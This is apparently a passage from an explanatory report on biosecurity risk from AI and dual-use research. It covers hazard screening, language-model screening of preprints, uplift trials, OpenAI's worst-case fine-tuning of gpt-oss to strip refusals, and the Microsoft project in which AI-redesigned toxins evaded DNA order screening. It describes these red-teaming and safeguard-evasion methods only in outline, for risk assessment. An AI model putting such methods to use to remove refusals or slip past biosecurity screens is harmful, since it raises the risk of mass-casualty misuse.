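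No one seems to have systematically counted how often biology papers give each answer. A count alone wouldn't show what share of hazardous papers the checklist catches. To estimate that, experts would have to check a random sample of the "N/A" papers for hazards the authors missed.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Screening for something rare produces mostly false alarms, even if the screeners are good. Suppose 10 of 1,000 projects are hazardous, and screeners catch 80 per cent of the hazardous projects and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would catch 8 hazardous projects, miss 2 and raise 99 false alarms. Only 8 of the 107 flags, or about 7 per cent, would be right.

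The table compares this case with other invented ones. In the last row, a second group of reviewers checks the 107 flagged projects and keeps the flag on 90 per cent of the real hazards and 10 per cent of the false alarms.

| Sensitivity | Harmless projects flagged | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 7% |
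| 90% | 20% | 9 | 1 | 198 | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | 5 | 5 | 10 | 34% |
| 80%, then a second check | 10%, then a second check | 7.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 42% |

In this example, raising sensitivity from 80 to 90 per cent catches one more hazard but adds 99 needless reviews. The extra reviews are well worth doing if that hazard is a pandemic virus, but not if it is a slightly better spam generator. The second check saves the final reviewers a lot of work, but it wrongly screens out some real hazards and can't recover the two that the first screeners missed.

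Only an audit of the unflagged projects can find the two missed hazards. Auditing a quarter of these 893 projects means examining about 223. Even if the auditors never make a mistake, they will find an average of 0.5 hazards, with a 56 per cent chance of finding neither (0.75 × 0.75). A random audit is therefore a poor way to catch individual hazards, but it may still deter researchers from lying, since up to one in four would be checked.

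An audit is more useful for measuring how well screening works. With 100,000 projects and the same error rates, screeners would miss 200 hazards. A perfect audit of a quarter of the negatives would find about 50 of them, enough for a good estimate of sensitivity. The US policy allows such an audit but doesn't require one. It also doesn't require the review body to publish its audit results, which outsiders would need to make the estimate.

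### How much have screeners missed?

Journals and funders have flagged very little biology as a security concern. In 2003, 32 journal editors, mostly American, agreed to change or reject papers whose potential harm outweighed their benefits. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) gives figures on what followed. In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the American Society for Microbiology's journals, 3 received extra security review. The Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, flagged two applications between 2009 and early 2014 and turned both down on scientific grounds.

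These figures are compatible with excellent or terrible screening. If one in 10,000 of the Nature group's submissions was hazardous, there were about 7 hazardous papers, and the 28 flags could have included all of them. If one in 100 was hazardous, there were 740, and the flags caught at most 4 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, because the figures don't include an independent check of the papers that passed.

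Rappert finds the low numbers remarkable. The United States had increased funding for biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, much of it for work likely to raise concerns. Scientific bodies, including the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, were also arguing that scientists needed more education about how others could misuse their work. Rappert attributes the small number of flags partly to how reviewers identify and describe security risks, and partly to a lack of information about review outcomes.

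The low numbers also influenced later screening. Based on experience up to 2007, the US government's biosecurity advisory board expected few projects to count as DURC, so it concluded that a researcher's initial check needn't take long. This is reasonable if the early screeners were good, but any hazards they missed would also have lowered the count and made a quick check seem sufficient.

Biosafety staff sometimes don't know whether their own institution conducts research covered by the DURC policy. Gillum and colleagues surveyed biosafety professionals in March and April 2024, and 520 people working in the United States responded. Of the 407 who answered a question about whether their workplace conducted such research, 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50, or 12 per cent, didn't know. Most also worked mainly on biosafety, which is largely about preventing accidents, rather than biosecurity,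 which includes preventing misuse. Of the 295 who described how they divided their time, 205 spent about three-quarters or more of it on biosafety, and only 17 spent that much on biosecurity.

In response to another question, 52 per cent of academic respondents said that their workplace reviewed experiments outside the DURC policy's scope, compared with 28 per cent of those in commercial organisations. Many universities evidently thought the official list too narrow. Respondents from places with larger biosafety teams were also more likely to report DURC. Perhaps institutions that do risky research hire more biosafety staff, or larger teams notice more of it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and its answers weren't checked for accuracy.

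### Screening with language models

Language models can screen far more papers than a committee could read. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried this on 52,713 biology preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from the server bioRxiv. They first searched titles and abstracts for a list of dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which narrowed the set to 2,361 preprints, or 4.5 per cent.

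They then gave the 1,000 most recent of these to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored each title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered DURC, three covered pathogens with pandemic potential, and five covered sensitive details such as production methods. The model scored every preprint three times, with the criteria in a different order each time. They flagged a preprint if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

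The system flagged 232 of the 1,000 preprints. If the same share held for all 2,361, it would flag about 550, or 1 per cent of the whole collection. That is more than 25 times the rate at the Nature group's journals. But a flag means only that an abstract contains material related to a known danger. One flagged preprint studied how bat coronaviruses spill over into new hosts, which public-health researchers have good reason to investigate.

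Sharma and colleagues also used the model to score 500 bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had excluded and 500 from a general science server. These groups averaged 0.020 and 0.001, compared with 1.16 for the 1,000 preprints that had passed the search. The model can therefore do the easy part of the job, which is to tell research on dangerous pathogens from unrelated work.

This check doesn't show that the keyword search caught every hazardous preprint. Even if a sample of 500 excluded preprints contained no hazardous ones, the true rate among those excluded could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, or 300 missed hazards among roughly 50,000 preprints.

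The scores also depended heavily on the model. When the researchers used gpt-oss-120b instead, the average score for the keyword-selected preprints fell from 1.16 to 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. No criterion quite reached the usual standard for reliable conclusions, and about half reached the lower standard for exploratory work.

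The paper also labels some criteria inconsistently. One criterion appears as "altered host range" in one place and "enhanced transmissibility" in another, so the counts for individual criteria are less reliable than the total.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't compare the scores with experts' judgments on a large scale, so the model's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are unknown. Even if a model gives the same answer three times, that answer could be wrong. The model was also given only titles and abstracts, while the details most useful to someone who wants to misuse the research tend to be in the methods section, supplementary files or code.

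For now, such a system is probably best used to help biosafety committees decide which submissions experts should read first, as Sharma and colleagues suggest. They also propose that preprint servers let authors declare sensitive content with structured checkboxes. An earlier trial at journals used a free-text box, which didn't capture how authors had assessed the risks. If a server had both a declaration and a model's score, its staff could look first at the papers where the two disagreed.

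Clearer criteria would make screening easier for both people and models. GPT-4.1 was least consistent on the criteria that Sharma and colleagues devised for the study, and they attribute this partly to ambiguous definitions. The US policy is similarly open to interpretation. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper published in September, recommends that federal agencies adopt an objective and transparent framework for DGOF research, with defined criteria that both experts and AI systems could apply.

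Fixed criteria would make decisions more consistent and give auditors something definite to check. They could also bring back the main weakness of a list, if researchers stop thinking about dangers the criteria don't cover. Agencies could limit this by adding an open question about other serious consequences, and by revising the criteria whenever auditors find a hazard missing from them.

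## Estimating what a release would add to a misuser's abilities

When screening flags a project, assessors next estimate its uplift, which depends on who is using the release. A chatbot that explains basic laboratory technique could help a history graduate a good deal but be no help to a professional virologist. Before choosing a test, assessors therefore need a scenario that specifies who the misuser is, which step of the harmful task the release would help with, and what that person would otherwise use.

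### Building a scenario

Developers often don't specify what skills and resources they assume a misuser has. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. One of them, Magic, describes an attacker with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies mention only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and at least three describe no attacker. As a result, two companies may appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

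Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes, each with four or five levels. The taxonomy is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, who can't correct a bad guess after release. The table shows the taxonomy's two worked examples.

| Attribute | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build automated tools around a model |
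| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Knows the concepts and can follow instructions |
| Organisation | Works alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Its own purpose-built computer systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

These profiles need different tests. The researcher already knows the biology, so assessors should test whether the model helps trained biologists plan and organise the work, rather than whether it can explain the biology. The criminals know little about their targets, so assessors should measure how much the model speeds up their research.

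The levels are harder to apply than they look. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots, which fits the lowest level of AI skill, but the profile assigns the second-lowest. The criminals rent their infrastructure, but the profile puts them at a level for people who control their own.

The taxonomy also covers only what attackers are able to do. Assessors have to estimate separately how many people would want to cause the harm, and for most kinds of misuse they have little evidence for that estimate.

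After choosing a misuser, assessors divide the harmful task into steps. In biology, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) distinguishes several achievements that people tend to confuse, including improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, building a viable organism and building a dangerous one. A model may excel at the early steps but be useless for the last. Researchers once repurposed a drug-discovery model within hours to list tens of thousands of possibly toxic molecules. Such a list might help a skilled chemist, but it wouldn't bring someone who can't make any of the molecules much closer to a weapon.

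The last part of the scenario is what the misuser would use without the release, such as a textbook, an older model or a hired expert. For a new protein-design model, a complete scenario might read: "A graduate student with access to a university laboratory uses the model to choose which changes to a virus to try. Without it, she would use an older public model and test more candidates." The assessors then need to estimate how many failed experiments the new model would save her.

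### Question sets and agent tasks

The cheapest test is a set of questions, which assessors can put to many models to compare their scores. Virologists with doctorates wrote the 322 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In 2025 SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran this and three other automated tests on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI was preparing to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of gpt-oss with extra training in biology did about as well as OpenAI's o3. It scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that anyone could already download.

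It's hard to say what 3 to 5 points mean for an attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) relies on automated tests but treats them as a proxy, and describes trials with people as the most direct measure. Experts also write the test questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

Agent tasks are closer to real work because the model has to use software and produce something that functions. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models ten times on each of three tasks: designing pieces of DNA, getting around the safety checks on DNA orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Biologists with programming experience spent a total of 175 hours on the same tasks. Every model that attempted a task outscored the median biologist on it.

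The experts' scores are a fairly low baseline. They averaged between 20 and 33 per cent, with only 9 to 13 people on each task. The experts had at most five hours per task and couldn't use AI. An attacker with a month might do much better without the model, which would make the model's contribution smaller.

Refusals also make the scores harder to interpret. Three models, including GPT-5.4, refused every attempt at the task on safety checks, while the two open-weight models rarely refused. Refusals provide some protection on a hosted service, but people can remove them from an open-weight model, so assessors need to know what that model can do without them.

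Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions, and a human assistant passed back any error messages. All three experiments produced the right DNA, a better success rate than in simulation, which had understated what the model could do with a little human help. This is probably because the model didn't always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep correcting the program until it ran.

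### Probing by experts

Experts can follow up a surprising answer, which a fixed test can't do. Some play the attacker, and others use the model as an assistant and judge how much it helps. Zhang reports that this kind of probing suggested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 speeds up research but can't produce truly novel insights. In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic still couldn't confidently rule out that the model could help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

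Panels can turn such judgments into scores. In a 2023 study, teams of three people using only the internet produced attack plans that judges rated at an average of 3.5 out of 9. Assessors can give other teams an AI model and see whether their plans score higher. The result still depends on who is on the teams and the panel.

Without a comparison group, experts may also mistake a pleasant experience for uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which people with AI models grew less convinced over six weeks that the models were helping, while people without them grew more convinced that they would have helped.

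### Trials with and without the tool

Hong and colleagues ran the trial whose result Parry and colleagues' forecasters misjudged. They randomly assigned 77 novices to work with AI models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working towards making a harmless virus. They got safety training but no technical instruction, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

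No more people finished the three main tasks with AI than without it, but the AI group did better on smaller measures. For example, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

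The study is decent evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but only 5 of the 76 did. This left the trial with a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They ran the pooled analysis after seeing this problem, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

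By contrast, Zhang describes a March 2026 study of written tasks by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, in which novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. Both trials used o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the difference in results probably comes more from the tasks than the models. In the laboratory trial, the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

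Trials also leave out parts of a real attack. Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, but a determined attacker might persist for longer than the trial's eight weeks and learn to use the models better. The trial ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results appeared in February 2026. Experts quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) say that biological data are uncertain and hands-on skill is hard to measure, so even a baseline for comparison is difficult to establish.

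### Testing the worst case before opening the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to consider how other people could modify the model. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested this by trying to make the model as dangerous as possible. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

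They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to solve biology problems with a web browser, using specialist datasets and laboratory instructions with errors inserted for it to find. They did similar work on its hacking skills.

The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

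OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether attackers could train the model to reach the High threshold and whether its release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Because another open model already scored as well or nearly as well on most of the tests, the company answered no to both questions and published the weights.

This method is much better than testing only the version the developer plans to release. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero only because it refused to answer. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues gave extra training only to their own model, which probably exaggerated its lead. But the biology results came from automated tests, and nobody checked whether the altered model helped novices in a laboratory.

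The second question has a weakness that better testing can't fix. If each developer compares its model only with the best one already available, small advances could add up to a large one even though no single release looks important. A developer could guard against this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet in 2022.

Few terrorists could pay for this kind of training, but one person could pay for it and post the altered model online for everyone else. Zhang notes that nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. People have already removed the refusals from many open models and posted the altered versions online.

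### From test results to a risk estimate

A test result doesn't show how much harm to expect. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimates the risk from individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic. He multiplies six quantities:

expected deaths a year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with a given level of education and enough money. L is the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of that group who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials without being caught. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths, and D is the average number of deaths if it does.

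Trials of novices provide evidence about L. In the scenario described earlier, AI raises L by 10 percentage points for science and engineering graduates and also helps them plan an attack. The table uses Righetti's central figures for these graduates, and the last row is the product of the others.

| Quantity | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates with enough money (A) | 20 million | 20 million |
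| Could make the virus (L) | 1% | 11% |
| Could overcome practical obstacles (O) | 33% | 33% |
| Would try in a given year (R) | 0.03 per million | 0.06 per million |
| Attack causes an epidemic (E) | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a graduate | 0.04% | 0.87% |

When Righetti includes biologists with doctorates and the rest of the population, AI raises his total from 0.15 to about 1 per cent a year, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The smaller increase mentioned earlier, from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, is the median estimate of the 11 experts and superforecasters who reviewed his work. In his model, biologists account for most of the risk without AI, but graduates account for most of it with AI because there are so many more of them.

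Righetti doubles R because more people might try if they thought they could succeed. A laboratory trial can't test this assumption, and without the doubling the figure for graduates would be about 0.44 per cent instead of 0.87.

The 10-point increase is also hypothetical. Hong and colleagues saw no sign of one in their trial but couldn't rule it out. At the upper end of their margin of error, AI would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 17 per cent.

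### How uncertainty multiplies

A simpler version of this calculation works for many kinds of misuse. Suppose 50 people a year try to break into a certain type of computer system, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of success without a new hacking tool and a 0.5 per cent chance with it.

- Without the release: 50 × 0.002 = 0.10 expected successes a year.
- With the release: 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 expected successes a year.

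The release adds 0.15 successes a year, or about one every seven years. If a success causes $10 million in damage on average, the expected cost is $1.5 million a year.

Now suppose assessors know only that each input lies between about a third of their central estimate and about three times it, a tenfold range.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 16 | 50 | 158 |
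| Added chance of success | 0.095% | 0.3% | 0.95% |
| Damage per success | $3.2 million | $10 million | $32 million |
| Added damage a year | $47,000 | $1.5 million | $47 million |

When three inputs, each with a tenfold range, are multiplied together, the highest answer is a thousand times the lowest. The answer reaches either extreme only if all three inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and lognormal, and each input has a 90 per cent chance of falling within its range, the 90 per cent range for the answer is about 54-fold (10 to the power of √3). But the errors may well be linked, since a tool that makes success easier may also attract more attempts.

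The reviewers of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* had the same problem. Their estimates typically spanned a range of about tenfold for the number of people able to make a virus, a hundredfold for the chance of an epidemic, and a thousandfold for expected deaths.

Assessors can still make useful comparisons. In the hacking example, the release multiplies expected successes by 2.5, regardless of how many people try or how much damage they do. If leaving out one component would lower the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent, it would remove two-thirds of the added risk. If legitimate users would lose very little without that component, the assessors could recommend leaving it out without knowing whether the total was $47,000 or $47 million.

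### Where estimates go wrong

Assessors can underestimate a model because they don't try hard enough to get good results from it. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they could generate more text while working. Earlier tests that allowed less text had therefore underestimated the models. After a release, thousands of users may spend months finding better instructions and adding tools. Developers can reduce this error by giving testers as much time and money as the attacker in the scenario would have, but they can't anticipate every technique. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

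Another mistake is to dismiss uplift because the information is already available. A determined person could eventually find most of a chatbot's information in a library, but many people give up first. The forum post *A call for a quantitative report card for AI bioterrorism* recommends treating capability as a cost rather than something a person either has or lacks.

Righetti estimates that about 32 per cent of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. If an AI model reduced a year's work to three months, four times as many of them would keep going long enough to finish, even if the model gave them only public information. These estimates rest partly on terrorist plots and surveys, so the exact ratio is doubtful, but an assessor who asks only whether the information is public would miss the effect.

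Assessors can also miss gains that come from combining tools. Suppose a harmful task has three steps, and a novice has a 10 per cent chance of completing each, and so a 0.1 per cent chance of completing all three. Three developers each release a tool that raises the chance for a different step to 50 per cent. Each tool alone raises the overall chance to 0.5 per cent, a gain of 0.4 percentage points. Together they raise it to 12.5 per cent, about ten times what adding up the three separate gains would suggest.

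Each developer could honestly report a small uplift, and the last to release would make the biggest difference. Assessors can't test every combination, but they can include the tools that their assumed misuser would most likely have. For a protein-design model, these might be a general AI agent that can run the software and a laboratory robot that can carry out the agent's instructions.

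## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

After estimating how much a release would help misusers, assessors choose its form. They have several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, and developers often combine them.

| Option | What it blocks | What it costs legitimate users | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Nothing | Nothing | Misusers get whatever everyone else gets |
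| Delay until a defence exists | Attacks before defenders are ready | Time, and the chance to check the results | Someone else finds the same thing first |
| Staged release | Early misuse of the strongest version | Months with a weaker version | Others build an equivalent between stages |
| Tiered access | Misuse by people who can't pass the checks | Paperwork, and exclusion for some | Users lie about themselves or pass the material on |
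| Removal of hazardous training data | Some of the model's dangerous skills | Worse results in related beneficial work | Users train the missing skills back in |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Requests that the safeguards recognise | Wrongly refused requests, and less privacy | Users disguise their requests or switch to an open model |
| No publication | Direct use of the work | All of its benefits | Leaks, theft and rediscovery |

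The value of delaying a release depends largely on whether anyone can build a defence in the meantime. In the best-documented case of this kind, Microsoft researchers found a weakness in the checks on DNA orders and spent two years deciding what to do with it.

### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for sequences that encode toxins or parts of dangerous viruses. In October 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, asked his colleague Bruce Wittmann whether freely available protein-design models could redesign a toxin so that this software would miss it. They generated thousands of versions of ricin, a well-known poison, on a computer. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the designs through their software, which did not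 flag them, as the researchers recalled in an interview with Microsoft Research.

Horvitz took a paper about the result to the workshop. A biosecurity official from the US National Security Council told him he probably shouldn't distribute it, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The researchers then followed the computer security custom of coordinated disclosure.

The researchers first had to decide whom to tell. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* describes a rule that Jacob Beal, whose group at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs, helped to work out. Anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

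The software makers had a first repair working within a week or two. But it might have worked only for ricin, so the team tested it on redesigned versions of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* says the confidential work took ten months. Around July 2024 the team disclosed the weakness and the repair together to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of DNA suppliers that now has more than 40 members in 10 countries.

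Publishing the work took longer than repairing the software. The team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full disclosure so that other scientists could check the results and build on them. Others thought an engineered pandemic would be so destructive that nobody should share such information. The team posted a cautious preprint in December 2024. The journal *Science* rejected the first submission because its description of the study was too vague for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz told The Tech that this didn't surprise him, since the team was trying to stop attackers from reproducing the study.

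*Science* finally published the paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), on 2 October 2025. It contains much more detail than the preprint. For each item, the authors had asked whether publication would make an attacker's work easier than it already was, given that the design models were public. They decided to withhold three things:

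- the redesigned sequences;
- the same sequences with a record of which ones the software had caught;
- the code that produced them.

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, now holds this material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why and lets them reply. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently. The rules allow IBBIS to declassify material once it is no longer dangerous, and provide for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

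### What the repair still missed

After the repair, the screening programs still missed an average of about 3 per cent of the designs that the team judged most likely to work. Few assessments can include such a measurement of residual risk. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports a much lower average detection rate, 72 per cent. The two figures are compatible because the 72 per cent isn't limited to the designs most likely to work.

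The 3 per cent doesn't measure an attack's chance of success, because nobody made any of the designs in a laboratory and the judgment about which would work rests on computer predictions. An attacker could also generate many designs, and at least one would probably get through, although the attacker wouldn't know which. They could find out from the record of which designs the software caught, which is a good reason to restrict it.

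In July 2026 much of the same team published a harder test of four screening programs, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the programs held up well without changes, while the other two needed upgrades. The team also cites a laboratory study with harmless proteins, which suggests that current design models may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and escape the repaired software. They expect the repair to fail if the models improve enough, and no replacement is ready. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who chairs the suppliers' consortium, would like a similar study every six months.

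The project went well partly because a few companies could fix the problem and wanted to. But the design models stayed public throughout, so a skilled attacker could have repeated the experiment at any time. The restrictions on the data mainly hinder people who couldn't have produced it themselves. They also don't help when a DNA supplier uses poor screening software or none.

Wittmann thinks the team took too long, a year and a half or more, to work out what to publish, and hopes that other teams will be able to copy the arrangement. Those teams may also have more help, because the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, founded in 2024, now coordinates the response to new weaknesses in screening software, according to Alexanian, Beal and Lababidi (2026) in *Coordinating Vulnerability Disclosure for Biosecurity Sequence Screening Tools*. They note that such weaknesses tend to affect several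 programs at once, so publishing one too early could expose much of the industry.

### When waiting is worth it

Researchers who wait for a repair before publishing a weakness risk an attacker finding it first. Suppose the repair takes ten months, and each month there is a 5 per cent chance that an attacker finds the weakness without the paper. If the researchers publish immediately, attackers can exploit it for ten months. If they wait, the expected exposure is about two months. With a 20 per cent monthly chance of discovery, the expected exposure rises to about five and a half months, so waiting still helps, but much less.

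This calculation assumes that the repair takes ten months either way. Publicity might speed it up, because customers would demand action. If publication shortened the repair to one month, publishing immediately would be better in both cases. Publicity probably wouldn't have saved much time in the Paraphrase Project, where the software makers finished the first repair in a week or two without it.

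Delaying publication of an attack is pointless when there is nothing to repair. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found it in 60 hours for about $100,000, working with one researcher.

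HAWK had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it, so publishing the attack put no users at risk. Its designers withdrew it the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Keeping the attack secret would have been more dangerous, because HAWK might then have become a standard. The case for delay would have been much stronger if banks had already been using HAWK, because they would have needed time to replace it.

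### Releasing in stages

A staged release lets a developer learn from a weaker version before deciding whether to release a stronger one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only the smallest version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

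The staged release of GPT-2 produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full model averaged 6.91 out of 10 and the next-largest version 6.72, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019). Releasing the full model therefore added little to what a propagandist could already do.

In August, before OpenAI released the full model in November, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size, which they described in *OpenGPT-2* (2019). Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI had withheld its model for nine months, but even people who couldn't afford to train one themselves had to wait only about six months for a substitute.

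Anthropic tried a different sequence in 2026, giving a strong model to defenders first. In April it let only selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model.

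The selected organisations therefore had a head start of about two months. Other organisations had none, though a small hospital or water company may need one more than a large software firm does. The head start may also have helped defenders less than the restriction suggests. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but found its practical advantage in discovering them unclear. This matters because defenders need to discover a flaw before they can repair it.

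### Hosted access with safeguards

Anthropic can filter requests to Fable 5 because it runs the model on its own computers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025, after tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

These safeguards vary widely in strength. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models' refusal rates on a set of dangerous biology questions ranged from under 10 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the questions.

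SecureBio estimates that the best hosted models are only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If so, even a perfect safeguard on a hosted model would delay misuse by only about four months for anyone willing to wait for an open-weight equivalent. That may be enough time to repair some software, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine.

The safeguards burden legitimate users. A vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask many of the same questions, so a strict filter blocks both. Users also have to let the company see their work, and they can't freely modify the model.

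Filters are even harder to design for specialised biological tools. A person can look at a picture and tell whether an image generator should have made it, but protein designs have no such obvious signs. In the Microsoft Research interview, Wittmann said, "There is no bad protein." He favours precautions across the whole system, such as checks on customers and DNA orders, over trying to make each model refuse dangerous designs.

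### Removing hazardous training data

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights can't rely on filters, because users can remove them. One alternative is to leave dangerous material out of the training data.

The Chinese laboratory Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing material on cyberattacks cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal reduced the increase from 57.5 points to 48, or by only about a sixth.

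Hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which is probably why the removal had such a limited effect. Moonshot could hardly have removed programming from the training data without ruining the product. The weights became public on 4 November (Sebastian Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026), so anyone with suitable data can now try to restore the missing skill.

In biology, dangerous data is easier to separate from the rest. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion DNA base pairs, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) points out that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. It is therefore somewhat less useful to people who would misuse it, but also to researchers who might have used it to study vaccines.

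Other researchers later undid part of this. They trained Evo 2 further on 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, after which it could identify, with modest success, variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that data removal alone isn't enough to prevent harmful retraining. Removing data still adds a step for a misuser, who needs the right data and some skill in training models. In this case the data were easy to get, because scientists routinely publish viral genomes.

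### Restricting new pathogen data

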